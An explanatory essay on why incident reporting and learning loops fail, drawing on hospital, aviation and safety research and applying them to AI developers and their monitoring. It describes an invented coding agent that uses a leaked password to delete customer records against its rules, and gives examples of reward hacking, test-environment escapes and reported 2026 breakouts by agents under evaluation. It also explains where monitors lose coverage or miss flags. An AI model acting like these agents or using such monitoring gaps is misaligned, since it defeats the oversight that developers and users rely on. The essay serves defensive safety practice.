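# Why Incident Learning Loops Fail Inside Organisations Deploying AI

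## What an incident learning loop is and how practice drifts

An incident learning loop is the cycle by which an organisation learns from things that go wrong. Someone detects and reports an event, someone else judges how serious it is, investigators look for causes, the organisation changes something, and someone later checks whether the change worked. Airlines, hospitals and chemical plants have run these loops for decades, and companies that build or use artificial intelligence now need them too. The loop can fail at any step, and the organisation's standards can slip even when every step is carried out and documented.

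### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because a remaining safeguard held. In *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, a study of Dutch workplaces, Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) point out that accidents and near misses result from similar failures, and that only later defences determine which one occurs. A near miss therefore offers much the same lesson as an accident, without the harm.

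Writers on AI do not agree on what "incident" and "hazard" mean. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, and note that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. They use "hazard" for a condition in a system that can lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, uses both words differently. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reserves "incident" for events that led to actual harm, and calls an event that could plausibly have done so an "AI hazard". The OECD framework collects hazards as well, so it can still capture near misses. But a company that adopted the OECD's definition of "incident" and asked its staff to report only incidents would not receive reports of near misses.

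### What an AI developer runs

A large AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic has released some of its models to the public and uses others only in-house, to write code or run experiments. Many models now work as agents, meaning they act through tools (a command line, a web browser, a company's code) over many steps instead of only answering questions.

A training environment is a set of tasks with automatic scoring, and the score is the reward used to train the model. A test environment is a closed computer system in which staff evaluate or train a model, for instance a simulated company network that the model tries to break into. Developers watch all of these settings with monitors, which are automated checks, often AI models themselves, that read a model's inputs, outputs or actions and flag some for attention. Some monitors also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model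 writes down before it answers or acts. Most large developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold.

What counts as an incident depends on the setting. The examples below are invented.

| Setting | An incident | A near miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released model | The model gives a user dangerous instructions that the developer's rules forbid | The model writes the instructions and a filter blocks them |
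| In-house agent | The agent deletes data that it had no permission to touch | The agent tries to, but its password has expired |
| Training environment | The model learns reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend) and the habit survives into a released model | Staff find the loophole and throw the training run away |
| Test environment | The model gets out and reaches outside computers | The model gets through one barrier and a second one stops it |
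| Monitor | The monitor stops reading some traffic and a harmful action passes | The monitor stops reading for a day on which nothing harmful happens |

Test environments need the most care, because tests are often designed to elicit bad behaviour. If evaluators try to tempt a model into deception and succeed, they have a test result, not an incident. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable models, makes the same distinction. An analysis for the California Assembly lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three are tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury, loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that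 behaviour. Tests can still produce incidents when containment fails. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out and compromised another company's live systems, in what *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls the Hugging Face incident.

### One incident, stage by stage

Suppose a company lets a coding agent tidy its test databases overnight. A written rule bars the agent from the production database, which holds the real customer records. One night the agent runs into an error and searches the machine for a way around it. It finds a production password that an engineer left in a configuration file months ago, logs in, and deletes 4,000 customer records. The company restores them from a backup by morning. The harm is slight, but this is still an incident because the agent broke the rule.

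*Detect.* A monitor that reads the agent's commands may flag the deletion, or a support worker may notice that some accounts have vanished. If the backup runs automatically, the deletion may go unnoticed.

To report the incident, the engineer who sees the alert in the morning has to write it down where other people will read it, even though she may be the one who left the password exposed.

*Triage* is the first judgement of how serious a report is and what should happen to it. A duty officer with forty other alerts reads "data restored, no customer impact" and can either close the report or escalate it to someone with the authority to stop or change the work.

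In the *investigate* step, a quick inquiry ends at "the agent ignored its instructions". Investigators doing a root cause analysis, a structured search for underlying causes, also ask why a live password was stored where the agent could read it, and why a written instruction was the only safeguard keeping the agent out of production.

In the correction step, adding another sentence to the agent's instructions would be a weak action, like a reminder or a training course for staff. Moving every password into a store that agents cannot open would be a strong one, because it makes the error hard to commit.

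In the *check* step, three months later, someone searches the machines for live passwords and gives the agent the same task to see whether it can still get through. This is necessary because a ticket can be marked "done" while the agent still has a way in.

Drupsteen and colleagues divide the loop more finely, into eleven steps grouped in four stages: investigating, planning, intervening and evaluating. They compare it with plan-do-check-act, the cycle behind many management standards and the usual model of continual improvement. In their model, each stage produces a result that the next stage needs. A company can skip the investigation and still issue recommendations, but they will probably be worse.

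### Why fair stages make a poor loop

Because each stage works only on what the previous one passes along, the losses multiply. If L is the share of incidents that end in a lasting fix, then

L = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is a conditional rate: the share of incidents that come through a stage, out of those that came through the stage before it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has detected 100 incidents and that each of the five remaining stages succeeds 80% of the time. Staff report 80 of the incidents, triage sends 64 of those on, investigators find the causes of 51, the company corrects 41, and 33 of the corrections hold up when someone checks. The overall yield is about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). If detection also works only 80% of the time, the yield falls to 26%. A manager who looks at only one stage could miss this loss, because an 80% success rate looks respectable.

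By the same arithmetic, making one of the five stages perfect raises the yield from 33% to 41%, while bringing all five up to 90% raises it to 59%. If any stage works only 20% of the time, the yield of the whole loop can't exceed 20%. British hospitals may be an example. Sujan (2018), in *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, reports that the National Health Service had collected over 4 million incident reports since 2003, more than three times the number held by an American aviation system that dates from 1976. Yet long-run studies gave little evidence that care had become safer. Staff told Sujan that their reports "disappeared into a black hole".

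Drupsteen and colleagues tried to measure how well organisations carry out each stage of learning from incidents. They surveyed Dutch safety professionals and analysed 303 complete responses from seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport. Of these respondents, 65% judged that their organisation investigated incidents well, 60% that it planned well, 51% that it carried out the plan well, and 38% that it evaluated the result well. The product of these figures is just under 8%, which the study gives as the share of "learning potential" that organisations use. Slides by Drupsteen (2013) add an earlier stage, acquiring information, at 75%, which lowers the share to 6%.

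These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because they count professionals who think a stage goes well, not actual incidents followed through the loop. They are also not conditional rates, so multiplying them is valid only if performance at one stage is unrelated to performance at the next. But one underlying factor explained 70% of the variation in the survey's performance scores, so workplaces that investigate well tend to evaluate well too. The share of workplaces that do well at all four stages could be as high as 38%. The decline from stage to stage is more credible than the product of the percentages. Almost every respondent (98%) had a formal procedure for reporting incidents, but only 53% had one for evaluating the fix, and respondents named evaluation as their main bottleneck more often than any other step. In three companies they visited, the researchers found no case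 in which anyone had evaluated whether a fix prevented further incidents.

### Correcting the error or questioning the rule

An organisation can still learn the wrong thing from a loop with high rates at every stage. In the 1970s the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, explains the difference with a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Switching the heating on or off to hold that temperature is single-loop learning, because it corrects errors against a fixed setting. Double-loop learning would require checking whether 68 degrees is the right setting.

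At the company with the stray agent, removing the password is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would mean asking why agents run unattended at night on machines that can reach customer data, and whether the money this saves is worth the risk. These questions are more awkward because somebody senior chose the arrangement.

Argyris thought that most organisations suppress double-loop questions without realising it, and that quality control systems and their audits are designed for single-loop learning. He gives the example of a large newspaper whose top managers fought each other constantly and hoped that a tighter financial information system would reduce the conflict. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones remained and the new system hid them. This is one anecdote from a consultant's own practice, but Drupsteen and colleagues saw something similar in the three companies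 they studied, where staff fixed local problems and often left the more complicated underlying causes alone.

### How practice drifts

A fault that nobody fixes will usually cause another incident, which gives even a weak learning loop another chance to catch it. Three independent chances at 33% each would catch the fault with a probability of about 70%. The real probability is usually lower, because whatever blocked the first report is often still there for the third, and by then people may have stopped finding the event remarkable. Meanwhile, everyday practice can gradually move away from the standard it was meant to meet, which safety researchers call drift.

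The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known account of why practice drifts in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997). He observes that no instruction settles every detail of a job, so people always have some choice in how they do it. He pictures those choices as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the business fails, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Management pushes away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and workers move away from the second by finding easier ways to do things. Both movements lead towards the third. Small, random variations in daily work keep turning up new shortcuts. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while someone keeps it going.

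People often fail to notice the movement because well-designed systems have several layers of defence, so when someone breaches one, the others hold and nothing visible happens. The password in the configuration file and the agent could do harm only once both were on the same machine. Two teams could each have made a sensible saving without knowing about the other's. Rasmussen finds this pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry capsizing, where the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passenger numbers and the timetable had each trimmed costs or effort in their own area. He argues that if someone had removed the final trigger, another would very likely have set off the accident later. He also doubts that wider safety margins help much, since people adapt and use them up. He would rather make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

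Rasmussen's model is a diagram whose arrows represent pressures he did not measure. He based it on field studies and accident reports. Accident reports cover only the organisations that crossed the safety boundary, so nobody can tell from them how many others moved towards it and then stopped.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people come to accept a departure from a standard as normal because they have repeated it without disaster. She developed the idea while studying the decisions that led NASA to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that she began by looking for misconduct. She picked the three most controversial rule violations for close study, found that the people involved had followed NASA's rules, and concluded that it was "mistake, not misconduct". Engineers had examined each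 sign of danger, judged the risk acceptable and treated the next successful flight as a precedent.

Normalisation can therefore happen without anyone cheating or covering up, and enforcing procedure more strictly may not stop it. For example, when an agent strays into production for the third time and staff restore the system from backup, a conscientious duty officer might look up the two earlier tickets, find both marked "restored, no impact, risk accepted", and accept the risk again. Staff have detected, reported and triaged the event according to procedure, and their record will make a fourth case easier to accept.

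Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are exposed to the same process, perhaps more than NASA was, because a young industry has no mature standard to measure itself against and tends to treat its current practice as the baseline. They concede that they cannot prove this is happening. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, which is consistent with normalisation but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

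## What staff report and what they leave out

The duty officer in the last example could look up two earlier tickets because somebody had written them, but often nobody writes one. An organisation cannot count unreported incidents from its own reports, so someone has to find incidents another way and then check which ones the organisation knew about. Government auditors have done this twice for American hospitals.

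### What American hospitals missed

The auditors work for the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which scrutinises Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (Levinson, 2012) describes how the office took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records, and physicians read the 420 cases that showed a possible problem. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. Some patients needed only brief treatment, and others died. The office then described each event to the hospital where it had happened and asked whether the hospital's incident reporting system had captured it.

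All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, but they had captured only 40 of the 293 events they answered for, or 14%. Staff were no more likely to report serious harm than minor harm, and had reported only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. They had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events involving catheters. A fall happens at a definite moment and hospitals train staff to report it, while catheter infections are common and come on slowly.

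The office repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 patients. Hospitals responded about 266 of them and had captured 94 (Maxwell, 2025, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*). The office put the share missed at 49%. It could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16% (Fierce Healthcare, *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*).

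| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 | 94 |
| Captured, with enough information on what followed | 40 | 48 |
| Investigated | 28 | 17 |
| Led to a change in the hospital | 5 | 11 |

The fall in missed events from 86% to 49% may overstate the improvement in reporting, because the two studies counted different things. In 2012 the inspector general's office asked about incident reporting systems, including special ones such as infection logs. In 2025 it also counted "other surveillance systems". Fierce Healthcare reports that reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring 40%. Much of the gain may have come from people and software searching for harm, with little change in how often nurses and doctors report it. The office has described the change in two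 ways. Maxwell writes that the figures suggest improvement, while HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview from September 2025, calls the results similar to those of more than a decade earlier.

The table also shows what happened to real events at several stages of the loop, which the Dutch survey of safety professionals could not do. In the first study, five of 293 harm events (1.7%) led to a change in policy or practice. In the second, at least 11 of 266 did (4%). If the 46 captured events with too little information led to changes at the same rate as the other 48, the figure would be about 8%. Not every harm event calls for a change, since the reviewers judged that better care could have prevented only 43% of the 2018 events. But most of the preventable harm still led to no change.

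Both studies rely on hospitals' accounts of old events. In the second study, hospitals answered in 2023 about patients they had discharged in 2018. Levinson notes that some hospitals may have lost records or withheld them for fear of lawsuits, so the true capture rate could be somewhat higher.

### Why the harm did not look like harm

In the second study, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* adds that staff could not separate the harm from the patient's underlying disease for 20% of missed events, and that the hospital did not normally record that type of event for 16% (Fierce Healthcare has 18%). Only 8% were events the hospital said its systems should have caught. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of these gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

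The first study found much the same. Administrators thought that staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable. The reasons they gave included that no one had made a visible error, that the harm was an expected side effect, and that such events are common in hospitals. The last reason makes drift harder to detect from reports. If staff report what strikes them as unusual, they become less likely to report a problem as it becomes more common.

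Another 25% of events were of types that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Reporting all of those would have raised the capture rate from 14% to 38%. The remaining events went unreported because of what people thought the system was for. Administrators the auditors interviewed at 34 hospitals said they wanted to hear about any instance of harm, but none of these hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report.

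These explanations came from the hospitals. An administrator explaining a missing report to a federal auditor may not know that a nurse was afraid to file it, and one who does know has reasons not to write that down. So although the studies are good evidence that definitions matter, they are a poor guide to how much fear affects reporting.

### How the aviation system works

Like the hospital systems, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is based on the idea that people who do the work see hazards first. It differs in who reads the reports and what happens to the people who file them.

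In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a close call and told their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. NASA, the space agency, took over running it in April 1976. The FAA still pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA, which does not license pilots and cannot punish them.

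NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew can report unsafe events and hazards to NASA in return for limited immunity. If the FAA later learns of the event by other means, it may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence, provided that the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have sent the report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years. The FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report, and NASA may not tell it. However, under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names left in.

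Two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can recognise hazards that a clerk would miss. They group reports about the same event and pick out those that need closer study. An analyst may telephone the reporter for details, which would be impossible if reports were anonymous from the start. NASA then returns the top strip of the form, with the name and address, to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. The remaining information goes into a database that anyone can search.

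When analysts spot a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, though NASA cannot order anyone to act. In 2023, for example, an alert about confusing taxiway markings led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger painted X in a better position. Another alert exposed a mismatch between the charts that pilots and controllers used for the same holding pattern. NASA also publishes extracts from reports in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, so pilots who file reports can see that somebody reads them.

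NASA had received about 2.07 million reports by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year. From 2014 to 2023 it issued 1,556 alerts, or roughly one for every 600 reports. The two largest named subjects, airport facilities and aircraft systems, together accounted for 44% of the alerts. A faded marking or a wrong chart suits this kind of alert well because it has a location and an owner, unlike a habit that has spread through a whole workforce.

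### What the reports showed before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents the analysis of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an accident investigator independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The board concluded that the operating practices of controllers and helicopter crews had drifted over the years as both groups came to rely on pilots seeing and avoiding each other.

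Reporting systems had recorded part of the hazard. One airline reporting programme held 85 pilot reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, or about 18 a year. The ASRS and several other systems held more. Controllers had used such reports to identify danger spots, including one where the aircraft later collided, and had proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but managers higher up in the FAA resisted the changes. The learning loop therefore failed after front-line staff had noticed and reported the hazard.

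A manager who saw only the pilots' reports would still have thought the problem much smaller than it was. Radar data that the FAA had not used for this purpose show that helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of airliners 5.6 times a month on average between 2018 and 2025, or about 67 times a year. The airline programme recorded about 18 close calls a year. Some pilots may have reported the same encounters elsewhere, and some may never have seen the other aircraft, so the ratio is not a reporting rate.

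Reporting systems also miss much of drift, because they collect occurrences and drift consists largely of ordinary days. FAA rules required a helicopter crew to see an aircraft before asking permission to keep clear of it by eye. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered before he had spotted the traffic, if he knew it was far away and no immediate threat. The NTSB thought the instructor on the accident flight probably had the same habit. When a pilot does this and lands safely, nothing about the flight feels like an event, so nobody reports it.

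Pilots in the Army brigade involved in the accident had filed no operational hazard reports on any subject in the year before it. The Army did not know how often its helicopters came close to airliners.

Reports can contain evidence of drift, but it is much harder to show that the ASRS prevents accidents. NASA can point to corrected charts and repainted markings, but nobody can say which of the original faults would have led to a crash. The system has covered the whole United States since 1976, so there is no comparable group of American pilots without it. Over the same decades airliners gained collision warnings, better engines and better training, all of which would have reduced accidents anyway. The evidence for the ASRS is that individual hazards have been found and fixed, and that people keep using it. A measured effect on accident rates would be stronger evidence, but the system's design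 makes that almost impossible to obtain.

### Why a high count can be a good sign

The ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, though flying did not become 22 times more dangerous. The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, so a manager who sees only the number of reports cannot tell which of the two has changed.

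Suppose one hospital ward has 20 medication errors in a month and its nurses report 90% of them, while another has 40 and its nurses report 20%. The first ward files 18 reports and the second files eight, so anyone judging by reports alone would think the safer ward was more than twice as dangerous.

Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared drug errors in eight units at two hospitals. Units whose nurses rated their managers' leadership more highly had higher rates of detected errors, though Edmondson had expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer. Rates varied roughly tenfold across the units. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then visited the units and interviewed staff. The units he found more open about mistakes tended to have more recorded errors. Edmondson concluded that the better-led teams were probably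 more willing to reveal errors, and that fear led staff elsewhere to hide them.

Edmondson studied only eight units and had no independent measure of how many errors each one really made. Some of the well-led units may have made more errors, for instance because they had sicker patients. Her study does rule out the assumption that a low number of reported errors means a safe team.

Managers often make that assumption anyway. An NTSB official told the board that managers in the FAA's air traffic organisation "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. A company that judges its team leaders by the number of incidents on their record would create the same incentive. The number of recorded incidents would fall, and senior management would take the drop as proof that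 its policy had worked.

Report counts are more useful when compared with a measure that does not depend on people's willingness to speak, such as the patient records the inspector general used or the radar data the NTSB used. If reports rise while the independent measure stays flat, people are probably becoming more open, but if both rise, the work is probably becoming more dangerous.

### Why people keep quiet

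Homendy cites research that found three common reasons pilots don't report: the effort it takes, fear of the consequences, and the belief that nothing will improve. The Army pilots whom investigators interviewed gave no reasons, and the NTSB recommended that the Army survey its pilots to find out their reasons.

Studies of nurses find the same reasons. Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, add uncertainty about which events to report and what to write. They also point out that hospitals sometimes do discipline the people named in reports, so the fear of punishment has some basis. In *Incident reporting systems* (Hewitt, Chreim and Forster, 2016), one physician at a Canadian hospital said that colleagues feared legal trouble, punishment from a superior, or damaging a working relationship by reporting another doctor.

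People also stay silent because they have already dealt with the problem. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson report on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. Most of the failures they saw were small obstacles, such as missing supplies or broken equipment. In more than nine cases out of ten, the nurse worked around the obstacle without telling anyone who could remove the cause. For example, a nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit. Her patients got fresh beds, but the other unit was now short, and whoever supplied the linen didn't find out about the shortage.

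Tucker and Edmondson describe the nurses as capable rather than lazy. They had patients waiting, and hospitals value people who solve problems without bothering others. But the more skilful staff are at workarounds, the less their managers hear about what is broken. The operations manager at Reagan National testified that controllers would, in their own phrase, "just make it work", and that this had become normal before the accident.

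Sujan has tried asking hospital staff about their daily "hassles" instead of their errors. Staff describe what got in their way and how they coped. This reveals workarounds and is less threatening than a form about mistakes. He concedes that rigorous evidence for such methods is still scarce.

### Does feedback help?

If people stop reporting because nothing seems to happen, telling them what happened ought to help. The Canadian study partly supports this. Hewitt and her colleagues interviewed 85 staff in two parts of one teaching hospital that used the same reporting software. In general medicine, staff mostly reported falls and medication errors after the fact and rarely reported near misses. A single manager usually looked into each report, and staff received limited feedback. In obstetrics and neonatology, staff also reported near misses and communication failures. A team from several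 professions investigated, staff received feedback in several ways, and they could point to changes that had followed from reports.

Both divisions used the same software, so it cannot explain the difference. But feedback was only one of many differences between them. Hewitt and colleagues also point to the influence of lawsuits, whether the professions trained together, and whether the system was introduced from the top down or the bottom up. They cite an earlier study in which reminding junior doctors to report raised the rate only briefly, so encouragement alone is probably not enough.

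The SAFE Loop, which Seferian and colleagues developed at a 915-bed hospital in Los Angeles, is an attempt to test feedback as part of a designed programme. The nurses on a ward first discuss which medication problems worry them most, and the ward's leaders choose one to target. After training in how to describe the conditions that led to an event, the nurses spend about three months reporting every case of the problem they see, especially near misses. Investigators interview staff for ten to fifteen minutes each and draw up a plan with the ward's leaders. Then they tell the nurses what they found and what will change.

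This design addresses several of the reasons staff stay silent. Nurses know exactly what to report, the extra work has an end date, and they see a result. The trade-off is that staff who concentrate on one problem will report less about others. That may be sensible, because a hospital may learn less from thousands of reports than another learns from fifty good ones. Earlier studies that the team cites found that only 32% to 65% of hospital incident reports contained usable information about underlying conditions.

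Giving feedback to staff who report incidents is a well-reasoned idea, but experimental support is weak and it is still unknown whether it works. The team tried an early version of the feedback process on two wards in 2019 and a refined version on one ward between 2022 and 2023. Nurses liked it and the steps were practical, but the team had picked wards with willing leaders and the tests had no comparison group. A randomised trial on 20 wards was still under way when the paper appeared in June 2025.

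### Reporting inside AI developers

An engineer who sees an agent do something it should not will normally file a ticket or message the team that runs the agent. Outsiders know little about how AI developers handle these everyday reports. They know more about whistleblowing channels, which are for employees who believe the company itself is doing something dangerous and fear the consequences of saying so.

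That fear became public in 2024. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI soon released former staff from the agreements. In June, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who reveal illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

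Some developers then put promises in writing. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. That month's version of Anthropic's safety framework provides for staff to notify a designated officer anonymously if they think the company has broken the framework. Anthropic also promises in it not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

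California's SB 53 made part of this law from January 2026. It forbids developers of the most capable models to retaliate against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a model contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Such developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and response. Its officers and directors must see the disclosures at least once a quarter, except those about themselves.

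The monthly update directly addresses the sense of futility that hospital staff describe, and few hospital systems offer anything like it. The rule on directors makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a complaint. But the law does much less for the everyday incidents that a learning loop needs.

Nobody could reasonably call the agent's deletion of 4,000 customer records a catastrophic risk, and the company may not have breached the act. The engineer who saw the alert may not count as a protected employee either, because the law covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If she left the password exposed, a ban on retaliation for speaking up does not promise her immunity for that mistake, whereas the FAA does promise immunity to a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation in time.

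Anonymity has drawbacks too. If an anonymous report leaves out which model was running, an investigator may have no way to ask. In a team of six, the details may identify the author anyway. The ASRS avoids some of these problems by keeping the reporter's name for a short time and then destroying the record. This works because the people who hold the name have no power over the reporter's career. Company lawyers running an internal channel cannot give the same assurance. A company could come closer by paying an outside firm to receive reports, question the reporter and pass on only the substance.

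None of this helps if staff do not know about a channel or do not trust it. SB 53 requires developers to notify the employees it protects of their rights, which should solve the first problem. Trust is harder to build, and it can vary within one organisation. Controllers at Reagan National said they felt comfortable using the FAA's confidential programme, and had filed about 40 reports a year through it. Yet some other staff in the same air traffic organisation feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would speak to investigators only after her retirement was final. A company-wide average from a staff survey could hide distrust in a team like hers.

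An AI developer could also use the inspector general's method, probably with less work, because hospitals had to reconstruct harm from patient charts, while an agent's commands can leave a complete log. Reviewers could read a random sample of these logs, mark every case in which an agent broke a limit, and check whether staff had filed a ticket for it. The share of cases without a ticket would show how much staff leave out. Reviewing those cases again would show whether staff had missed the event, thought it normal, or noticed it and decided not to report it.

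## What automated monitoring catches and misses

An AI developer can depend less on staff reports than a hospital does, because software can read an agent's logs whether or not anyone files a ticket. It can therefore catch incidents that staff would leave unreported out of fear or embarrassment, as nurses and pilots sometimes do. But a monitor can flag only what appears in the logs it receives. It also classifies some harmful actions as harmless, and it can raise more false alarms than people have time to read.

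### How developers watch their models

Companies layer several automated checks on the models they release, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. During a conversation, filters and fast classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "allowed" and "forbidden") screen what the user types and what the model writes. Slower classifiers then examine the flagged exchanges more thoroughly. Other monitors periodically search the accumulated logs for problems the fast checks may miss.

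A classifier that blocks in real time can prevent harm, but it has to work quickly, and its false positives interrupt legitimate users. Later review can cover the whole transcript, the record of everything the model read, wrote and did, but the harm may already have happened.

Developers use a similar mixture on the agents that work for their own staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes "asynchronous monitoring", which happens after the event, from interventions that block an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company reviews the transcripts of its internal coding agents offline. It confines the most autonomous agents to sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or uses classifiers to block their actions, and software checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

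Reviewing every transcript is expensive, so companies often review a sample, which works well for finding recurring faults but can easily miss a rare disaster. If an agent did something terrible in one transcript and reviewers read a random 5% of them, they have a 5% chance of reading that one. If a fault recurs in 50 transcripts, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

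Developers also track quality metrics, such as scores on standard tests, and rely on user complaints. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure covers only detected incidents, so we can't tell from it what share both people and monitors missed.

### Three ways to miss an incident

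A monitoring system can fail because it does not cover the activity, because it covers the activity but does not flag it, or because nobody reads the flag. The coding agent that deleted 4,000 customer records might have run on a machine whose logs never reached the monitor. The monitor might have received the log but classified the deletion as part of the tidying. Or it might have flagged the deletion correctly, but in a queue that nobody opened until the following week.

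These three rates multiply, as the stages of the learning loop do:

share noticed = coverage × detection rate × share of flags read

Suppose a company's monitor covers 70% of agent activity and flags 90% of the incidents in that activity, and staff read 80% of the flags. The company will notice about half of its incidents (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.50). Managers who know only that the monitor "catches 90%" may spend money on improving detection when wider coverage would help more. Flagging every incident in the covered activity would raise the share noticed from 50% to 56%, while extending the existing monitor to all activity would raise it to 72%.

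Gaps in coverage are easier to overlook than poor detection or unread flags. When a monitor has a poor detection rate, its owners will sometimes learn about a problem it missed in another way, and a queue of unread flags grows visibly longer. A system that isn't monitored produces no flags, so it looks the same as one in which nothing has gone wrong.

### Activity that nobody was watching

At the end of July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A month later the company admitted that its large security and monitoring effort since the spring had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including a few in real time, but generally it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

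This left monitoring limited where the risk was unusually high. A cybersecurity evaluation measures how well a model can attack computers, so evaluators usually run it without the safeguards that would block an attack in a released product. Anthropic points out that such tests also reward persistence and working around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. The outside partner had built the test environment, and Anthropic had relied largely on that environment's configuration to contain the model, but a configuration error left an internet connection open.

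Anthropic has since built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also extended its offline monitoring to "most" other internal use of agents built on its frontier models. It asked outside testers to monitor their runs continuously, using a monitor whose instructions state what the exercise permits. Those instructions matter because a command that is legitimate against a practice target can be a crime when run against a real company.

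The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to close a similar gap. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its own evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them, including real-time monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Two organisations with considerable expertise in AI risk had both left some of their most dangerous tests without adequate live monitoring. They probably thought they were already watching the model, because tests record what it does, but a test score shows only whether the model solved the problem and not what else it affected along the way.

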